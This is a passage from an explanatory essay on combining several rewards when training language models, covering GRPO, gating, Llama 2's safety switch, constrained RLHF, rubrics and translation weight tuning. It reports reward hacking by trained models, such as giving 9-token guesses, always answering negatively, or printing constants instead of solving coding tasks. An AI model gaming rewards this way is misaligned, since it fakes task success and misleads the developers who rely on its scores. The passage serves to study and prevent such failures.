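Normalising rewards removes differences in their units, but one reward can still be much easier to earn than another. Li and colleagues trained a small model with one reward for correct answers to math problems and another for answers under 200 tokens. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, the model answered 1 without showing any working. The correct answer is 4. When they trained the same model on correctness alone, it reached the correct answer in 205 tokens. With the two rewards added together, both replies earn one point, but a short guess always earns at least that point, whereas a solution over the length limit earns it only if the answer is correct.

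### Why the easy reward wins

Li and colleagues analyse a mathematical model in which a policy chooses among three actions. One earns nothing. The easy action always earns the easy reward and occasionally earns the hard one too. The hard action can earn the hard reward but sometimes fails. Compatibility, η, is the chance of earning both rewards, and is the same for the easy and hard actions. The success rate, ρ, is the chance that the hard action earns the hard reward when it doesn't earn both.

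When η = 10% and ρ = 90%, the easy action earns both rewards 10% of the time and only the easy reward 90% of the time, for an average total of 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.10. The hard action earns both rewards 10% of the time, only the hard reward 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and nothing 9% of the time, for an average total of 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. The table compares the two actions under several combination rules.

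| Combined objective | Easy action | Hard action |
|---|---|---|
| Hard reward alone | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Plain sum | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 · hard + 0.1 · easy | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Easy reward counts only if the hard one is earned (1 for both, 0.5 for the hard reward alone) | 0.10 | 0.51 |

Under the plain sum, the easy action scores (1 − η)(1 − ρ) = 0.09 higher than the hard one. This gap disappears only if the hard action never fails or every attempt earns both rewards.

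The theorem covers every symmetric rule (one whose result stays the same if the two scores are swapped) that gives more for one reward than for none and never gives less when a score rises. Li and colleagues prove that if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of the easy action towards 1 from any starting policy that gives all three actions a nonzero probability. The proof replaces each random update with its average.

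When a response doesn't earn both rewards, the easy action still earns one, while the hard action sometimes earns none. The easy action therefore has the higher average advantage under any policy. As training makes the easy action more common, it receives more of the updates, so its lead grows.

A developer could miss this displacement early in training. In one calculation, the policy starts with a 45% chance of taking the hard action and a 5% chance of taking the easy one. Both actions beat doing nothing, so the hard action becomes more common at first. Once the policy has almost stopped doing nothing, the easy action starts to replace the hard one. The easy action takes about 10,000 updates to reach 99%, and a million in some other settings, so a real training run could end before the easy action takes over. The displacement is faster on harder problems, because a lower ρ widens the gap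 between the two actions.

Because η is fixed, no action in the model can come to earn both rewards reliably. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the outcome a builder would hope for, a policy that writes short, correct solutions. Such a policy would average nearly 2 points and beat both of the others, so it takes an experiment to find out whether training reaches it.

### Tests on mathematics and programming

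Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard math problems, limiting responses to 512 tokens. One set of runs rewarded correctness and brevity. Another rewarded correctness and any negative final answer, to imitate a faulty grader. Only about 5% of the problems have negative answers. The table gives pass@4, the share of test problems for which at least one of four sampled answers was correct.

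| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Plain sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 · correctness + 0.1 · other | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Each reward normalised (MO-GRPO) | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
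| Gate on correctness | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

Models trained on the plain sum with a brevity reward ended up giving 9-token answers, and models trained on the sum with a reward for negative answers gave a negative answer almost every time. Normalising each reward didn't help here, although it had prevented reward hacking in the translation tests of Ichihara and colleagues.

The 0.9 and 0.1 weights worked in the negative-answer test at 4 billion parameters but failed at 1.7 billion, where every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 on the negative-answer reward led to the same collapse and lower weights only delayed it. Adding a KL penalty to the plain sum gave no useful compromise, because a penalty weight of 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse and a weight of 1 prevented almost all learning.

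The response limit probably made these tests harsher than usual. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model averaged 497 tokens per response, so the 512-token limit must have cut off many solutions, and correct answers were rare when training began. But the negative-answer reward also hurt two Llama models that started with about 50% and 55% of answers correct. Training on the plain sum lowered their accuracy to 6.5% and 6.1%, whereas training on correctness alone raised both to about 77%.

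The brevity reward did less consistent damage to the Llama models. The 8-billion-parameter model still reached between 55% and 62% accuracy when trained on the plain sum or the minimum, because it learned to solve problems within the 128 tokens allowed. Training with the gate was barely better, at 63%, and training on correctness alone reached 77%.

The largest model, Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, had a higher limit of 4,096 tokens. With brevity as the second reward, accuracy was 58% with the plain sum, 66% with the gate and 71% with correctness alone. With the negative-answer reward, accuracy with the plain sum matched accuracy with correctness alone for most of the run, then fell to 4%.

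In the programming task, a program counted as correct only if it passed every test, including one with a large input. The second reward went to programs that used less than 60 milliseconds of processor time. In a separate set of runs, the limit was 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met.

| Training reward | Under 60 ms, 1.7B | Under 60 ms, 4B | Under 3 ms, 1.7B | Under 3 ms, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
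| Untrained | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.176 | 0.459 |
| Correctness alone | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.325 | 0.593 |
| Plain sum | 0.096 | 0.350 | 0.000 | 0.108 |
| Each reward normalised | 0.148 | 0.372 | 0.016 | 0.123 |
| Gate on correctness | 0.355 | 0.595 | 0.335 | 0.585 |

These are also pass@4 scores. In one example, the model trained on the plain sum wrote a program that printed a constant without reading its input. The gated model replaced a slow nested loop with a faster method that gave the right result. With the larger model and the 60-millisecond reward, 21.5% of the gated model's programs were both correct and faster than a human-written solution, compared with 16.4% after training on correctness alone and 20.1% with the plain sum. With only 185 test problems, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

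### Whether the objective or the training is at fault

The brevity results for the 4-billion-parameter model show how well each trained policy does on the other objectives. Accuracy here is the share of individual answers that were correct, and the last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Under 200 tokens | Correct and under 200 tokens | Plain sum | 0.9/0.1 sum |
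|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 50.3% | 19.9% | 11.8% | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Plain sum | 20.7% | 100% | 20.7% | 1.21 | 0.29 |
| 0.9/0.1 sum | 20.0% | 100% | 20.0% | 1.20 | 0.28 |
| Minimum | 20.5% | 100% | 20.5% | 1.21 | 0.28 |
| Gate | 43.8% | 70.5% | 33.2% | 1.14 | 0.46 |

Training on the plain sum worked, since none of the other policies has a higher plain sum. The problem is the weights, which give 9-token guesses a higher sum than mostly correct solutions.

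The 0.9/0.1 sum failed for a different reason. The policy trained on it scores 0.28 on it, while the policy that never received a brevity reward scores 0.47. These weights would have ranked the policies sensibly, but GRPO didn't maximise the weighted sum. When every answer in a group is wrong, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight on brevity, as it did for the length reward in the previous section.

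Li and colleagues calculate how small the weight on the easy reward must be when no response can earn both. Without the division, the hard action wins if the ratio of the easy weight to the hard weight is below ρ. With the division and a success rate of 30%, the ratio must stay below about 0.21 if training starts favorably, and even 0.001 is too high if it starts unfavorably. They tested training without the division only with equal weights, so using unequal weights there is an obvious and simple remedy still to try.

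The policy trained on the minimum also scored lower than the gated policy on the minimum itself. With two yes-or-no rewards, the minimum gives a point only when a response earns both, which the gated policy's responses did 33.2% of the time, compared with 20.5% for the policy trained on the minimum. Only 0.3% of the untrained model's responses were both correct and short. Many of those were probably lucky guesses, so training on the minimum reinforced guessing. In the mathematical model, the minimum gives the easy and hard actions the same average reward, so it doesn't favor attempting a full solution.

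### Gating on the hard reward

The gate in these experiments, called trust-anchored gating, uses the formula

combined objective = hard · (1 + λ · easy) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a correct answer earns 0.5, and a correct, brief one earns 1. The minimum gives no such partial credit for correctness alone. In the same mathematical model, Li and colleagues prove that GRPO with this reward drives the policy towards the hard action from any starting policy, for any positive λ, provided that the hard action sometimes succeeds. As λ varied from 0.25 to 4, the smaller model's accuracy ranged only from 25.4% to 28.2%, compared with 31.0% when only correctness was rewarded.

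The gate can't confine brevity to problems that the model can solve briefly. With the 4-billion-parameter model, short wrong answers rose from about 8% of responses with the correctness reward alone to 37% with the gate, although they received no reward. The model apparently learned a general habit of brevity from the problems where short answers were rewarded. In the GDPO experiments, the gate worked better than lowering the weight.

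Li and colleagues also propose a way to choose the reward that should control the gate. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps, then measure each copy's KL divergence per token from the starting model. The reward that changes the model least becomes the anchor. They average the divergence over the trained copy's responses, so learning a shortcut that was rare before training counts as a large change.

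This procedure chose correctness as the anchor in every test. On the Qwen mathematics tests, the other reward moved the model between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did. But a reward that the model can barely learn from would also move it very little. If nearly every response is already in English, for example, a reward for writing in English might become the anchor. A builder who knows that correctness matters most can skip the procedure.

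The evidence for the gate is still limited. Li and colleagues invented the second rewards for these tests, and some were deliberately faulty. Their largest model has 30 billion parameters, much smaller than leading systems. The method also assumes that one reward should take priority, which is less clear for helpfulness and safety than for correctness and brevity. Their paper is a preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

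### Llama 2's switch between two scores

*Llama 2* describes a rule that gives priority to safety only in some cases. Its safety and helpfulness models both give scores between 0 and 1, and training uses

- the safety score, if developers tagged the prompt as likely to elicit an unsafe response or the safety score is below 0.15
- the helpfulness score otherwise.

The developers then convert the chosen score back to an unbounded scale and normalise it, partly to balance it against the KL penalty. The rule never adds the two scores together, so high helpfulness can't offset an unsafe answer to a tagged prompt. But it can rank answers to an untagged prompt strangely.

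| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A and C are nearly identical, but A gets the highest score because it barely passes the threshold. C, which the rule classes as unsafe, scores higher than D, which is safe but useless. On tagged prompts, by contrast, helpfulness doesn't count, so replacing a refusal with an equally safe and more useful answer doesn't raise the policy's score.

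The choice of 0.15 matters for the same reason. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. The rule would have scored the other 45% on helpfulness if their prompts had no tag, so it depends heavily on the tags.

Meta's developers tested whether more safety data would reduce helpfulness. They trained six versions of the model, keeping the helpfulness data fixed and increasing the safety data from none to about 100,000 examples. The average safety score rose substantially and the average helpfulness score stayed the same. This is encouraging, but the scores came from the same reward models used in training, and the experiment didn't compare the switch with another rule.

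### Constraints with moving weights

A developer can also set a limit on one component and maximise another. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the best-known version for chatbots, Safe RLHF. It trains a helpfulness reward r and a separate model of harm c, then maximises

average r − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to average c ≤ τ.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a penalty, λ · (average c − τ), whose weight λ changes during training. This weight is called a Lagrange multiplier. The developer repeatedly improves the policy with λ fixed, then updates

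λ ← max(0, λ + step size · (average c − τ)).

Suppose the limit is 0.1, the average harm is 0.3 and the step size is 0.5. The multiplier rises by 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.1, so the next policy update puts more emphasis on avoiding harm. If harm falls below the limit, the multiplier falls. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) extends this method to several rewards, some with preference weights and others with multipliers. The policy still maximises a weighted sum at any moment, but the developer chooses an acceptable level of harm instead of a weight, which is easier to explain if the harm scores have a clear meaning.

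A limit on average harm can still allow serious failures. If harm ranges from 0 to 1, a policy can meet a limit of 0.1 by giving a completely harmful answer to one prompt in ten and harmless answers to the rest. Several later methods therefore replace the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a limit on the whole distribution of harm.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises another objection. The usual guarantee covers an average of the policies produced during training, but a developer has to deploy a single policy, and averaging the parameters of a large model is impractical. The paper instead uses a fixed multiplier and applies the penalty only while average harm is above the limit. The developer has to choose that multiplier, and the limit still applies to average harm.

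Constraints can also stop training from pushing a reward too far. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied combinations of reward models that each track the target only up to a certain level. They found that correlations between the rewards shift those levels, so testing each reward separately can give the wrong limit. Their method uses multipliers to keep each reward within its useful range, and they report better evaluation results.

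*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a single reward model and found the limit by training without a KL penalty and plotting the reward against a gold model's score, which requires a measure of the target. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a version that searches for the limits during a single run, but according to a later paper on transforming rewards, finding them still relies on knowing the target. The replication also found a practical fault. The original method passed the multipliers through a function that kept them between −1 and 1, which made them change too slowly, so they stayed high for too long after training had met the constraint. Cutting them off at −1 and 1 worked instead.

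The Lagrangian runs by Li and colleagues required at least half of the responses to earn the easy reward, whereas Moskovitz's method would limit how far that reward could rise. Once most answers were short, the multiplier fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The 4-billion-parameter model still gave 9-token answers at the end, with a pass@4 of 0.222. The policy had stopped producing worked solutions, so the correctness reward could only reinforce guesses. A cap on the easy reward might have prevented this by acting earlier, but it wouldn't require the short answers to be the correct ones.

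### Sums that stop rewarding excess

In a plain sum, an excellent score on one component can compensate for a poor score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, limit this by transforming each reward before adding:

combined objective = sum over rewards of log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The score r_ref belongs to a reference response that counts as good enough for that prompt. For a reward model trained on comparisons, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that people would prefer a response with score r to the reference. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If people judge each property independently, the product is the probability that the response is good in every respect.

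| Response | Beats the helpfulness reference | Beats the harmlessness reference | Plain sum of r − r_ref | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Y | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 0.45 |

The plain sum gives both responses the same score. The transformed sum scores X higher, and with a KL weight of 1, the ideal policy would raise the odds of X over Y by a factor of 1.8. Gains above the reference shrink quickly. A response that matches its reference scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so further improvement in that component can add at most 0.69. Far below the reference, a one-point improvement adds almost a full point.

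Wang and colleagues tested this with a small PaLM 2 model and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. A response won if it beat the starting model's median response on both. The sum of the transformed scores won more often than the best of nine weightings of the ordinary scores, both in reinforcement learning and when choosing the best of up to 191 responses. It did so even at small distances from the starting model, where there was little reward hacking, so the gain there probably came from favoring balanced responses. The advantage was much larger at large distances. In separate tests with one reward at a time, the transformation also reduced two shortcuts, writing lists and telling people to consult a professional.

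The combined tests, like the ensemble tests of Eisenstein and colleagues, used a larger reward model as the judge. It was trained on the same preference data as the smaller models, so it may have shared some of their errors.

In this method, choosing the references takes the place of choosing weights. A lower helpfulness reference makes helpfulness easier to satisfy, so training concentrates on harmlessness. If a reference is far too low, the incentive to improve that component fades too soon. With a reference that is far too high, the transformation has almost no effect and the rule becomes a plain sum. Using the same reference for every prompt gave worse results than leaving the reward untransformed, since a reward model's zero point can differ between prompts. Wang and colleagues instead estimated the references from the starting model's responses, using the median or the 75th percentile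 in the combined tests.

The transformation can't help with yes-or-no rewards. Each reward has only two possible values, so transforming both rewards in the same way changes only the gap between those values. GRPO's normalisation cancels that change, so the advantages are identical to those of the plain sum. When Li and colleagues ran this version, it collapsed just as the plain sum did.

### Adding up a checklist

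A rubric combines many yes-or-no rewards into one objective. It is a checklist for a particular prompt, and a language model judges whether a response satisfies each item. Developers use rubrics for tasks such as medical advice, where a program can't check the answer. Undesirable items have negative weights. The standard rule, as given in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), divides the total weight of the satisfied items by the total positive weight and limits the result to between 0 and 1. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses another version, which gives points for avoiding an undesirable item and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

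Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 2 for plain language, 2 for listing side effects and 1 for suggesting a follow-up visit, and subtracts 3 for citing a source that doesn't exist.

| Response | Standard rule | Points for avoiding faults |
|---|---|---|
| Right drug, nothing else | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Everything except the right drug | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| The same, with an invented source | 0.20 | 0.38 |
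| Empty | 0 | 0.23 |
| Follow-up visit and an invented source | 0 | 0.08 |

The two formulas usually have the same effect on training. Before the limits apply, they differ only by a constant and a scale, both of which GRPO removes. But the limit at zero matters because, under the standard rule, it gives the last two responses the same reward, so training can't discourage the invented source.

Under both formulas, a response that names the wrong drug can score the same as one that names the right drug by satisfying three easier items. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation. Raising the weight on the drug item would separate the two responses, but it wouldn't help on a prompt where every sampled response names the wrong drug, because the easier items would then determine all the score differences within the group.

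A rubric offers no protection if some of its items reward shortcuts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes rubric rewards as less prone to over-optimisation than a single preference model, which may be true when the items are well chosen. The three-reward test by Li and colleagues is a small example of a rubric that rewards shortcuts. Its items were correctness, brevity and negative answers. After training on their sum, the 4-billion-parameter model gave short, negative answers every time, and only 1.8% were correct, compared with 50.3% after training on correctness alone. Rubric dropout, which randomly leaves out items during training, also ended at 1.8%, while the gate kept accuracy at 45.2%.

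Grouping rubric items is one way to limit compensation. A response gets credit for a group only if it satisfies every item. If the right drug and the list of side effects were in one group, a response that named the wrong drug would get no credit for listing side effects. This works like taking the minimum score within the group and has the same weakness, since a model that rarely satisfies every item gets little help in learning the individual ones.

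*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also describes an implicit method, in which a language model reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single score. Developers don't have to set numerical weights, and the model could in principle mark down an answer that names the wrong drug, however good the rest is. But the model's trade-offs between criteria may vary from prompt to prompt, and developers have no formula that shows what they are.

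## How the weights are chosen

When a formula has explicit weights, someone has to choose them. Early statistical translation systems gave their two models equal weight, as Bayes' rule suggests. The field turned to tuning once systems combined more scores, as Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel explain in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations* (2012). Engineers tune a system by trying different weights on a small held-out set and keeping those that do best on a quality measure.

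### Exact search along a line

*Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced what became the standard method, usually known as MERT. It looks for the weights that give the fewest errors, or the highest BLEU, on the tuning set. Gradient-based methods can't do this because the error stays flat until the weights have moved far enough for a different candidate translation to score highest, and then changes in a step.

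MERT finds these steps exactly by varying one weight and holding the others fixed. Each candidate's combined score is then a straight line. With a fluency weight of 1 and a faithfulness weight of γ, the three German translations from the first section score

- A: −56.0 − 10.81γ
- B: −64.0 − 6.13γ
- C: −70.0 − 6.44γ.

As in the first section, B overtakes A at γ = 8/4.68 ≈ 1.71, the only positive value of γ at which the chosen translation of this sentence changes. Suppose a second sentence in the tuning set switches from a translation rated 50 to one rated 45 when γ passes 3.

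| Faithfulness weight | First sentence | Second sentence | Total rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.71 | 48 (A) | 50 | 98 |
| 1.71 to 3 | 49 (B) | 50 | 99 |
| Above 3 | 49 (B) | 45 | 94 |

Any weight between 1.71 and 3 is equally good here. The full procedure, as Macherey, Och and colleagues describe it in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (2008), has four steps:

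1. Translate the tuning set with the current weights and keep a list of the best candidates for each sentence.
2. Choose a direction, which may change one weight or several together. Find the crossings for every sentence, put them in order, and move to the interval with the lowest total error.
3. Repeat with other directions.
4. Translate the set again with the new weights, add any new candidates to the lists, and return to step 2. Stop when the lists and the weights no longer change.

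The search is exact along each line but can still end at a poor combination of weights, so Macherey and colleagues also try random starting points and random directions. *Optimal Search for Minimum Error Rate Training* gives an algorithm that finds the best combination overall for a fixed set of lists, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of sentences.

A larger problem is that step 2 considers only the candidates already on the lists. New weights may rank those well and still lead the next search to bad translations that weren't on any list. With lists of 50 candidates, the first round of tuning lowered a Chinese–English system's score on its own tuning set by more than 27 BLEU points, and the system took about five rounds to recover. When Macherey and colleagues replaced the lists with lattices, compact graphs that can each encode more than two octillion translations,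 the first-round loss fell to less than half a point.

In some cases, tuning with lists produced weights that did worse on new text. For English–Chinese, both methods ended with almost the same score on the tuning set, 39.7 with lists and 39.6 with lattices, but on new text the weights from lists scored 36.5 and those from lattices 38.8. Macherey and colleagues attribute this gap to the early collapse, which left the list-based weights far from their sensible starting values. The two procedures also updated the weights on different schedules, so the number of candidates may not explain the whole difference.

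### Random search, human judges and live tests

Random search is simpler and doesn't need scores that change linearly with the weights. *Facebook AI's WMT21 News Translation Task Submission* (Tran, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) describes its use in a translation competition. The team fixed the direct model's weight at 1 and drew 1,000 random settings for the channel weight, the language model weight and a length penalty, each between 0 and 2. They kept the setting that did best on a validation set. Each trial only had to rerank candidates the system had already generated.

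A thousand random trials are enough to choose three weights. They are almost certain to include one of the best 1% of settings, and have a 63% chance of including one of the best 0.1%. A regular grid of the same size would test only ten values of each weight. With thirty weights, however, even the best 1% of settings might all be poor.

Reranking with the tuned weights raised BLEU by an average of 0.5 for translation into English and 0.2 for translation out of English, though the German–English score fell by 0.1. These averages may slightly overstate the gains, because the team measured them on a 2020 news test that it had also used to choose other settings.

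Keeping the best of 1,000 settings also brings back the optimiser's curse. If all the settings were equally good and each measurement had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 BLEU, the winner would look about 0.65 BLEU better than it was. The real effect is smaller, because similar weights mostly produce the same translations and so have similar measurement errors.

Where no automatic measure is good enough, developers can generate outputs at a few settings and ask people to compare them without knowing which setting produced which. This limits the number of settings they can test, because each comparison between settings needs many judgements. *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* (Cer, Manning and Jurafsky, 2010) reports a human comparison of pairs of tuned systems on 200 sentences, with three judgements per pair of translations.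 A 57.5% preference was statistically significant, but a 55% preference was not. Measuring a preference to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 independent comparisons, and comparing five settings takes at least four such measurements.

Companies with many users can run an A/B test instead. They randomly assign users to the current weights or new ones, then compare the groups on a chosen measure. Unlike a fixed tuning set, this captures how people's behavior changes when the weights change. But detecting small effects requires very large groups. Under the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise from 10% to 10.1% in the share of users who reply to a post takes about 1.4 million users per group. A two-week test also can't show whether users who reply more now will leave by next year.

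### Weights learned from preferences

Developers can also fit the weights to comparisons. They record how much the two options in each pair differ on every component, then choose weights w so that

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁ · difference₁ + w₂ · difference₂ + …)).

This is the reward-model formula from earlier, except that the components are already trained and only a few multipliers need to be learned. Suppose the fit gives 0.5 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. A response that leads by 2 on helpfulness and trails by 0.5 on safety has a net lead of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the formula predicts that it wins 38% of the time. The fit adjusts for differences in scale between components, because doubling a component's scores halves its fitted weight. However, the comparisons have to include conflicts between the qualities being weighed. If the safer response is also the more helpful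 one in nearly every pair, the comparisons provide very little evidence of how people would trade one quality for the other.

Pairwise ranking optimization (PRO) applies this idea to translation, with an automatic metric in place of the judges. According to Nakov and colleagues, it samples 5,000 pairs of candidates per sentence, discards pairs whose scores differ by 0.05 or less, and trains a ranker on up to 50 pairs with the largest differences. PRO can fit thousands of weights, whereas MERT works well only with a small number.

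### What the tuning set teaches

All these procedures optimise a stand-in for the target, using a limited sample, one set of components and one method of searching for outputs. The fitted weights can be wrong if the stand-in differs from the target, if the sample differs from the inputs the finished system receives, or if that system uses different components or a different search method.

PRO's translations were too short, and Nakov and colleagues traced most of the problem to BLEU+1, the score PRO uses in place of BLEU. BLEU covers a whole collection of sentences and multiplies a score for matching phrases by a penalty for output shorter than the human reference. PRO scores each sentence separately, so BLEU+1 adds one match to each phrase count to avoid zeros. This raises the matching score without changing the length penalty, so short output scores relatively better.

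On three tuning sets, PRO's output was between 95% and 98% as long as the references. With BLEU computed over a collection, it matched their length. MIRA, an optimiser that normally gets the length right, also produced short translations when it used BLEU+1. Adding one word to the reference length in the penalty brought PRO's output to about 99% of the reference length and raised BLEU on new text by between 0.04 and 0.65 points.

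Weights that give translations the right length on the tuning set may give the wrong length on other text. In one of the Arabic–English tuning sets that Nakov and colleagues used, the English references were about 1.25 times as long as the Arabic. In a test set the ratio was 1.18, and weights tuned on the first set made translations of the second too long.

Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015) found in *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* that, under MERT, the ratio of output length to source length had a correlation of 0.98 with the ratio of reference length to source length in the tuning set. The weights reflected how wordy particular translators had been on particular sentences. The table shows average BLEU for Arabic–English when the weights came from the shortest, middle or longest half of each tuning set.

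| Tuned on | Tested on short sentences | Tested on middle sentences | Tested on long sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 47.26 | 50.71 | 50.82 |
| Middle | 46.53 | 51.11 | 51.31 |
| Long | 46.23 | 50.84 | 51.74 |

Weights worked best on sentences of the same length as those they were tuned on, although the largest loss from a mismatch was only about one point. Guzmán and colleagues recommend choosing a tuning set whose sentences are about as long as those the system will translate.

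A metric that agrees well with human judgement may still be a poor one to tune for. Cer and colleagues tuned the same translation systems separately for several metrics, including TERp, which counts the edits needed to turn a system's output into a reference translation. In earlier studies, TERp had matched human judgements better than BLEU. People still preferred the BLEU-tuned Chinese–English system to the TERp-tuned one for 57.5% of sentences. For Arabic–English, there was no real difference.

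Cer and colleagues suspect that their systems lacked the components needed to exploit what newer metrics measure. Unstable tuning may also have contributed. Five runs from different random starting points gave BLEU scores with a standard deviation of 0.3 when tuned for BLEU, but 2.5 when tuned for TERp. A developer who tunes only once could easily credit the metric for a good result that was due to chance.

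Macherey and colleagues suggest several ways to make tuning more reliable. Engineers can limit the range of each weight, or give a small bonus for leaving a weight at its starting value. They can also merge neighboring intervals that have the same error, which makes the chosen weight less likely to fall in a narrow gap that exists only in the tuning set.

### A weight is not a measure of importance

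Fitted weights depend on each model's reliability, as the earlier example with unequal errors showed, and on the overlap between models. They therefore don't show how important each model is, although that is a natural way to read them. *Parameter Tuning*, a guide to the translation literature, describes them this way when it says that systems weight their models "according to their importance".

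In *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013), Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues combined six language models by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. They tuned the weights, which add up to 1, to minimise perplexity on held-out text.

| Model | Perplexity alone | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 1,024 units | 51.3 | 0.61 |
| Neural network, 512 units | 54.5 | 0.13 |
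| Neural network, 256 units | 58.3 | 0.00 |
| Kneser-Ney (word counts) | 67.6 | 0.06 |
| Stupid Backoff (word counts) | 87.9 | 0.20 |
| Maximum entropy | 101.3 | 0.00 |
| All six combined | 43.8 | |

Stupid Backoff got the second-highest weight despite being the second-worst model. The smallest neural network predicted text much better than Stupid Backoff but got no weight. Chelba and colleagues call the result somewhat surprising and don't explain it.

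Overlap is a likely explanation. Suppose that three models estimate the same quantity. The first has an error variance of 1. The second makes the same errors as the first plus a little independent noise, for a total variance of 1.2. The third has independent errors with a variance of 4. The best weighted average gives them weights of 0.8, 0 and 0.2. The second model gets no weight, despite being far more accurate than the third, because it adds no information to the first. Without the first model, its weight would be 0.77. The smallest neural network may overlap with the two larger ones in the same way, since it is a reduced version of them.

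### Options that no weights select

A weighted sum can't select some reasonable responses, however well its weights are tuned. Suppose three responses score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on helpfulness and safety. With weights of w and 1 − w, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. One of the first two totals is always at least 0.5, so no weights select the balanced response. If the balanced response scored 0.55 on both, it would have the highest total for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

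If the builder cares only about long-run averages, this gap doesn't matter, because the system can choose between the two extreme responses with equal probability, which averages 0.5 on both qualities and beats the balanced response. When a policy can randomise freely, every efficient combination of averages is best under some set of weights, but the weights become hard to use. At w = 0.5, every mixture of the two extremes has the same weighted sum, so the sum doesn't determine the proportions. At w = 0.51, the best policy always gives the helpful, unsafe response. A KL penalty makes this change gradual. If the starting model gives each response a third of the time and β = 0.1, the ideal policy at w = 0.5 gives each extreme 38% of the time and the balanced response 23%.

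Randomising between the two extremes doesn't help if every response has to be acceptable. A person who asks one medical question still gets either a useless answer or a dangerous one, whatever the average across users. If the target is the product of the two scores, the balanced response has a value of 0.20 and both extremes have a value of 0, so a coin flip between them also has a value of 0. A builder who wants the balanced response needs a different rule for combining the scores, such as a product, a minimum or a limit on each component.

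### A plain sum against specialised optimisers

The same question comes up when one neural network learns several tasks. Each task has a loss, a measure of the network's error, and the usual method minimises a weighted sum of the losses. Specialised multi-task optimisers treat the tasks separately at each update. Some remove the part of one task's update that would undo progress on another.

Two papers from 2022 found little benefit from specialised multi-task optimisers. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues) gave every loss a weight of 1 and added standard techniques for stabilising training and preventing overfitting. This plain sum matched or beat the specialised optimisers on common supervised and reinforcement learning tests. The paper suggests that the optimisers work partly by preventing overfitting, which simpler techniques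 can also do. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues) reports large experiments on language and vision tasks. The specialised methods achieved no result that ordinary training on a weighted average of the losses couldn't match, so earlier claims of an advantage may have come from poorly tuned baselines.

Later work qualifies this result. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved that for linear networks with too few parameters to fit every task perfectly, a weighted sum generally can't reach all the efficient trade-offs and tends to miss the balanced ones, as in the three-response example. In their experiments on real data, specialised optimisers found balanced solutions that no tested weights produced. Finding good weights also takes much more computation as tasks are added.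 In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Bejnordi (2023) therefore search for them by training a population of models in parallel.

A tuned sum is therefore a strong baseline, and more complicated optimisers should have to beat it. But these studies mostly measured success on the same tasks that supplied the losses, so they provide little evidence about rewards that a model can earn without doing what the builder wants. Li and colleagues found that a plain sum could fail badly with such rewards.

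### Choosing the balance after training

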